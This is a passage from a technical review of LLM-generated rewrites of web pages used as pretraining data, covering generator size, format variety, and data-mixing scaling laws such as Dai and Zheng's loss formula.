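Differences between model families were larger. With 1.7 billion parameters each, SmolLM2 averaged 16.55 over four formats and Qwen 3 averaged 14.49. Qwen followed the instructions more closely. In a sample of 1,000 mathematics rewrites, all of its outputs contained both a problem and a solution, compared with 68% of SmolLM2's. But 115 of Qwen's outputs began with the same text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. The researchers conclude that varied output matters more than consistent formatting. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it specifically on rewriting tasks, which may explain part of its lead.

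The next table shows how the source pages and the human text mixed with them interact. All the rewrites are tutorials, and "low-quality" pages are those the classifier rated 0 or 1 out of 5.

| Human half of the mixture | Other half: more of the same pages | Other half: rewritten selected pages | Other half: rewritten low-quality pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected pages | 11.82 | 14.30 | 12.99 |
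| Low-quality pages | 8.83 | 13.61 | 9.63 |

Replacing half of the selected pages with rewritten low-quality ones raised the score by 1.17 points. Low-quality pages can therefore be useful after rewriting, but only when mixed with selected pages. Mixed with unrewritten low-quality pages, the same kind of rewrites raised the score by 0.80 points and left it below that of selected pages alone. Rewriting the selected pages worked better than either mixture. The web corpus DCLM scored 13.77 with no rewriting, so a developer who has access to it would gain nothing by choosing the mixture that scored 12.99.

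The researchers used these findings to build FinePhrase, the dataset from which Roberts and colleagues took their rewrites. Its table-style portion, mixed with selected web pages, scored 17.18. Generating all 1.35 billion rewrites took about 1/24 of the computing time an earlier project needed to produce 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter generator.

These scores are a weak guide to loss on human text. Compared with DCLM alone, table rewrites raised the score on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, by 18.7 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag from 9.25 to 7.66. The researchers note that some of the gain may come from text that resembles benchmark questions.

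In *BeyondWeb*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) also found diminishing returns from larger generators. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of selected web text and 10 billion tokens of rewrites. Average accuracy on 14 benchmarks was 47.3% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama generator, 48.8% with a 3-billion one and 49.2% with an 8-billion one. Training on the web text twice gave 45.5%. The researchers work for DatologyAI, which sells data curation and benefits if customers believe that a good recipe matters more than a large generator.

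Groups without that interest also report that the benefit of larger generators levels off, though at different sizes. Kang and colleagues got better results when they increased the generator from 3 to 8 billion parameters, but not from 8 to 70 billion. Roberts and colleagues found that generators the same size as the trained model could be useful when human text was scarce.

*BeyondWeb* also gives evidence for using several formats. Models trained on question-and-answer rewrites gained early and then levelled off, while models trained on BeyondWeb's more varied rewrites kept increasing their lead over models trained on web text. But here too the rewrites differed in more than variety, because BeyondWeb's came from a selected part of DCLM and the question-and-answer rewrites came from RedPajama, a web corpus with little filtering.

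### Setting weights with small training runs

Developers who mix human sources such as Wikipedia, books and code often set the weights with a mixture scaling law. The method has four steps:

1. Train a few dozen small models on different mixtures of the sources.
2. Measure each model's loss on held-out text from every domain of interest.
3. Fit a formula that predicts these losses from the weights.
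4. Find the weights with the lowest predicted loss on the target, and use them for the large run.

The fitted formula can reflect the limits of real models, unlike the KL calculation. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, derived one from a simplified picture of learning. They assume that domains share common skills, such as basic grammar, but have separate rare ones. The loss on domain i is then approximately

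L_i = E_i + c_i/x_i^(b_i) + A_i/(w_i · D)^(a_i)

E_i is the irreducible loss, and D is the total number of training tokens. x_i measures how many of the domain's skills the model has the capacity to learn. Domains share this capacity, so raising one domain's weight can increase the loss on others. The last term is the error from training on too few examples of the domain.

Without the last term, the best training weights would equal the domains' shares of the target. The last term shifts weight towards domains that are harder to learn. For example, if only this term mattered and two equally important domains both had an exponent of 0.3, a domain with twice the other's A would have a best weight of 63%. The best mixture for a real learner can therefore differ from the target even when the sources could be mixed to match the target exactly.

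Dai and Zheng fitted their formula to one-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. On mixtures left out of the fit, its average error was 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for an earlier formula by Shukor and colleagues that has seven times as many parameters. Dai and Zheng also used models with 200 million parameters to choose weights for one with 700 million. Adjusting the weights for the larger model gave a lower loss than copying the weights that worked best at the smaller size.

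A developer could treat each generator as a separate data source and measure the loss on human text. Shukor and colleagues' formula suits this case because the text used to measure loss need not be one of the training sources. With four generators and a human corpus, the formula would have 11 parameters to fit at a fixed scale, and a few dozen small training runs could be enough to fit them.

None of these experiments fitted a separate weight to each generator. Schaffelder and Gatt gave every generator an equal share. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* and *BeyondWeb* compared generators using one per run. Dai and Zheng's sources were domains such as Wikipedia and GitHub rather than generators.

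Their formula may also work less well for generators than for domains. It assumes that rare skills are separate, but two generators that rewrite the same pages pass on many of the same rare facts. In simulations, the formula stayed accurate when up to 40% of the rare skills overlapped, but rewrites of the same pages could overlap far more. The formula's error is also large compared with the effects it would have to predict. Its average error was 0.034 in loss, while doubling the share of rewrites from one third to two thirds changed the loss by only about 0.02 nats in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Moving weight from one competent generator to another would probably change the loss even less.
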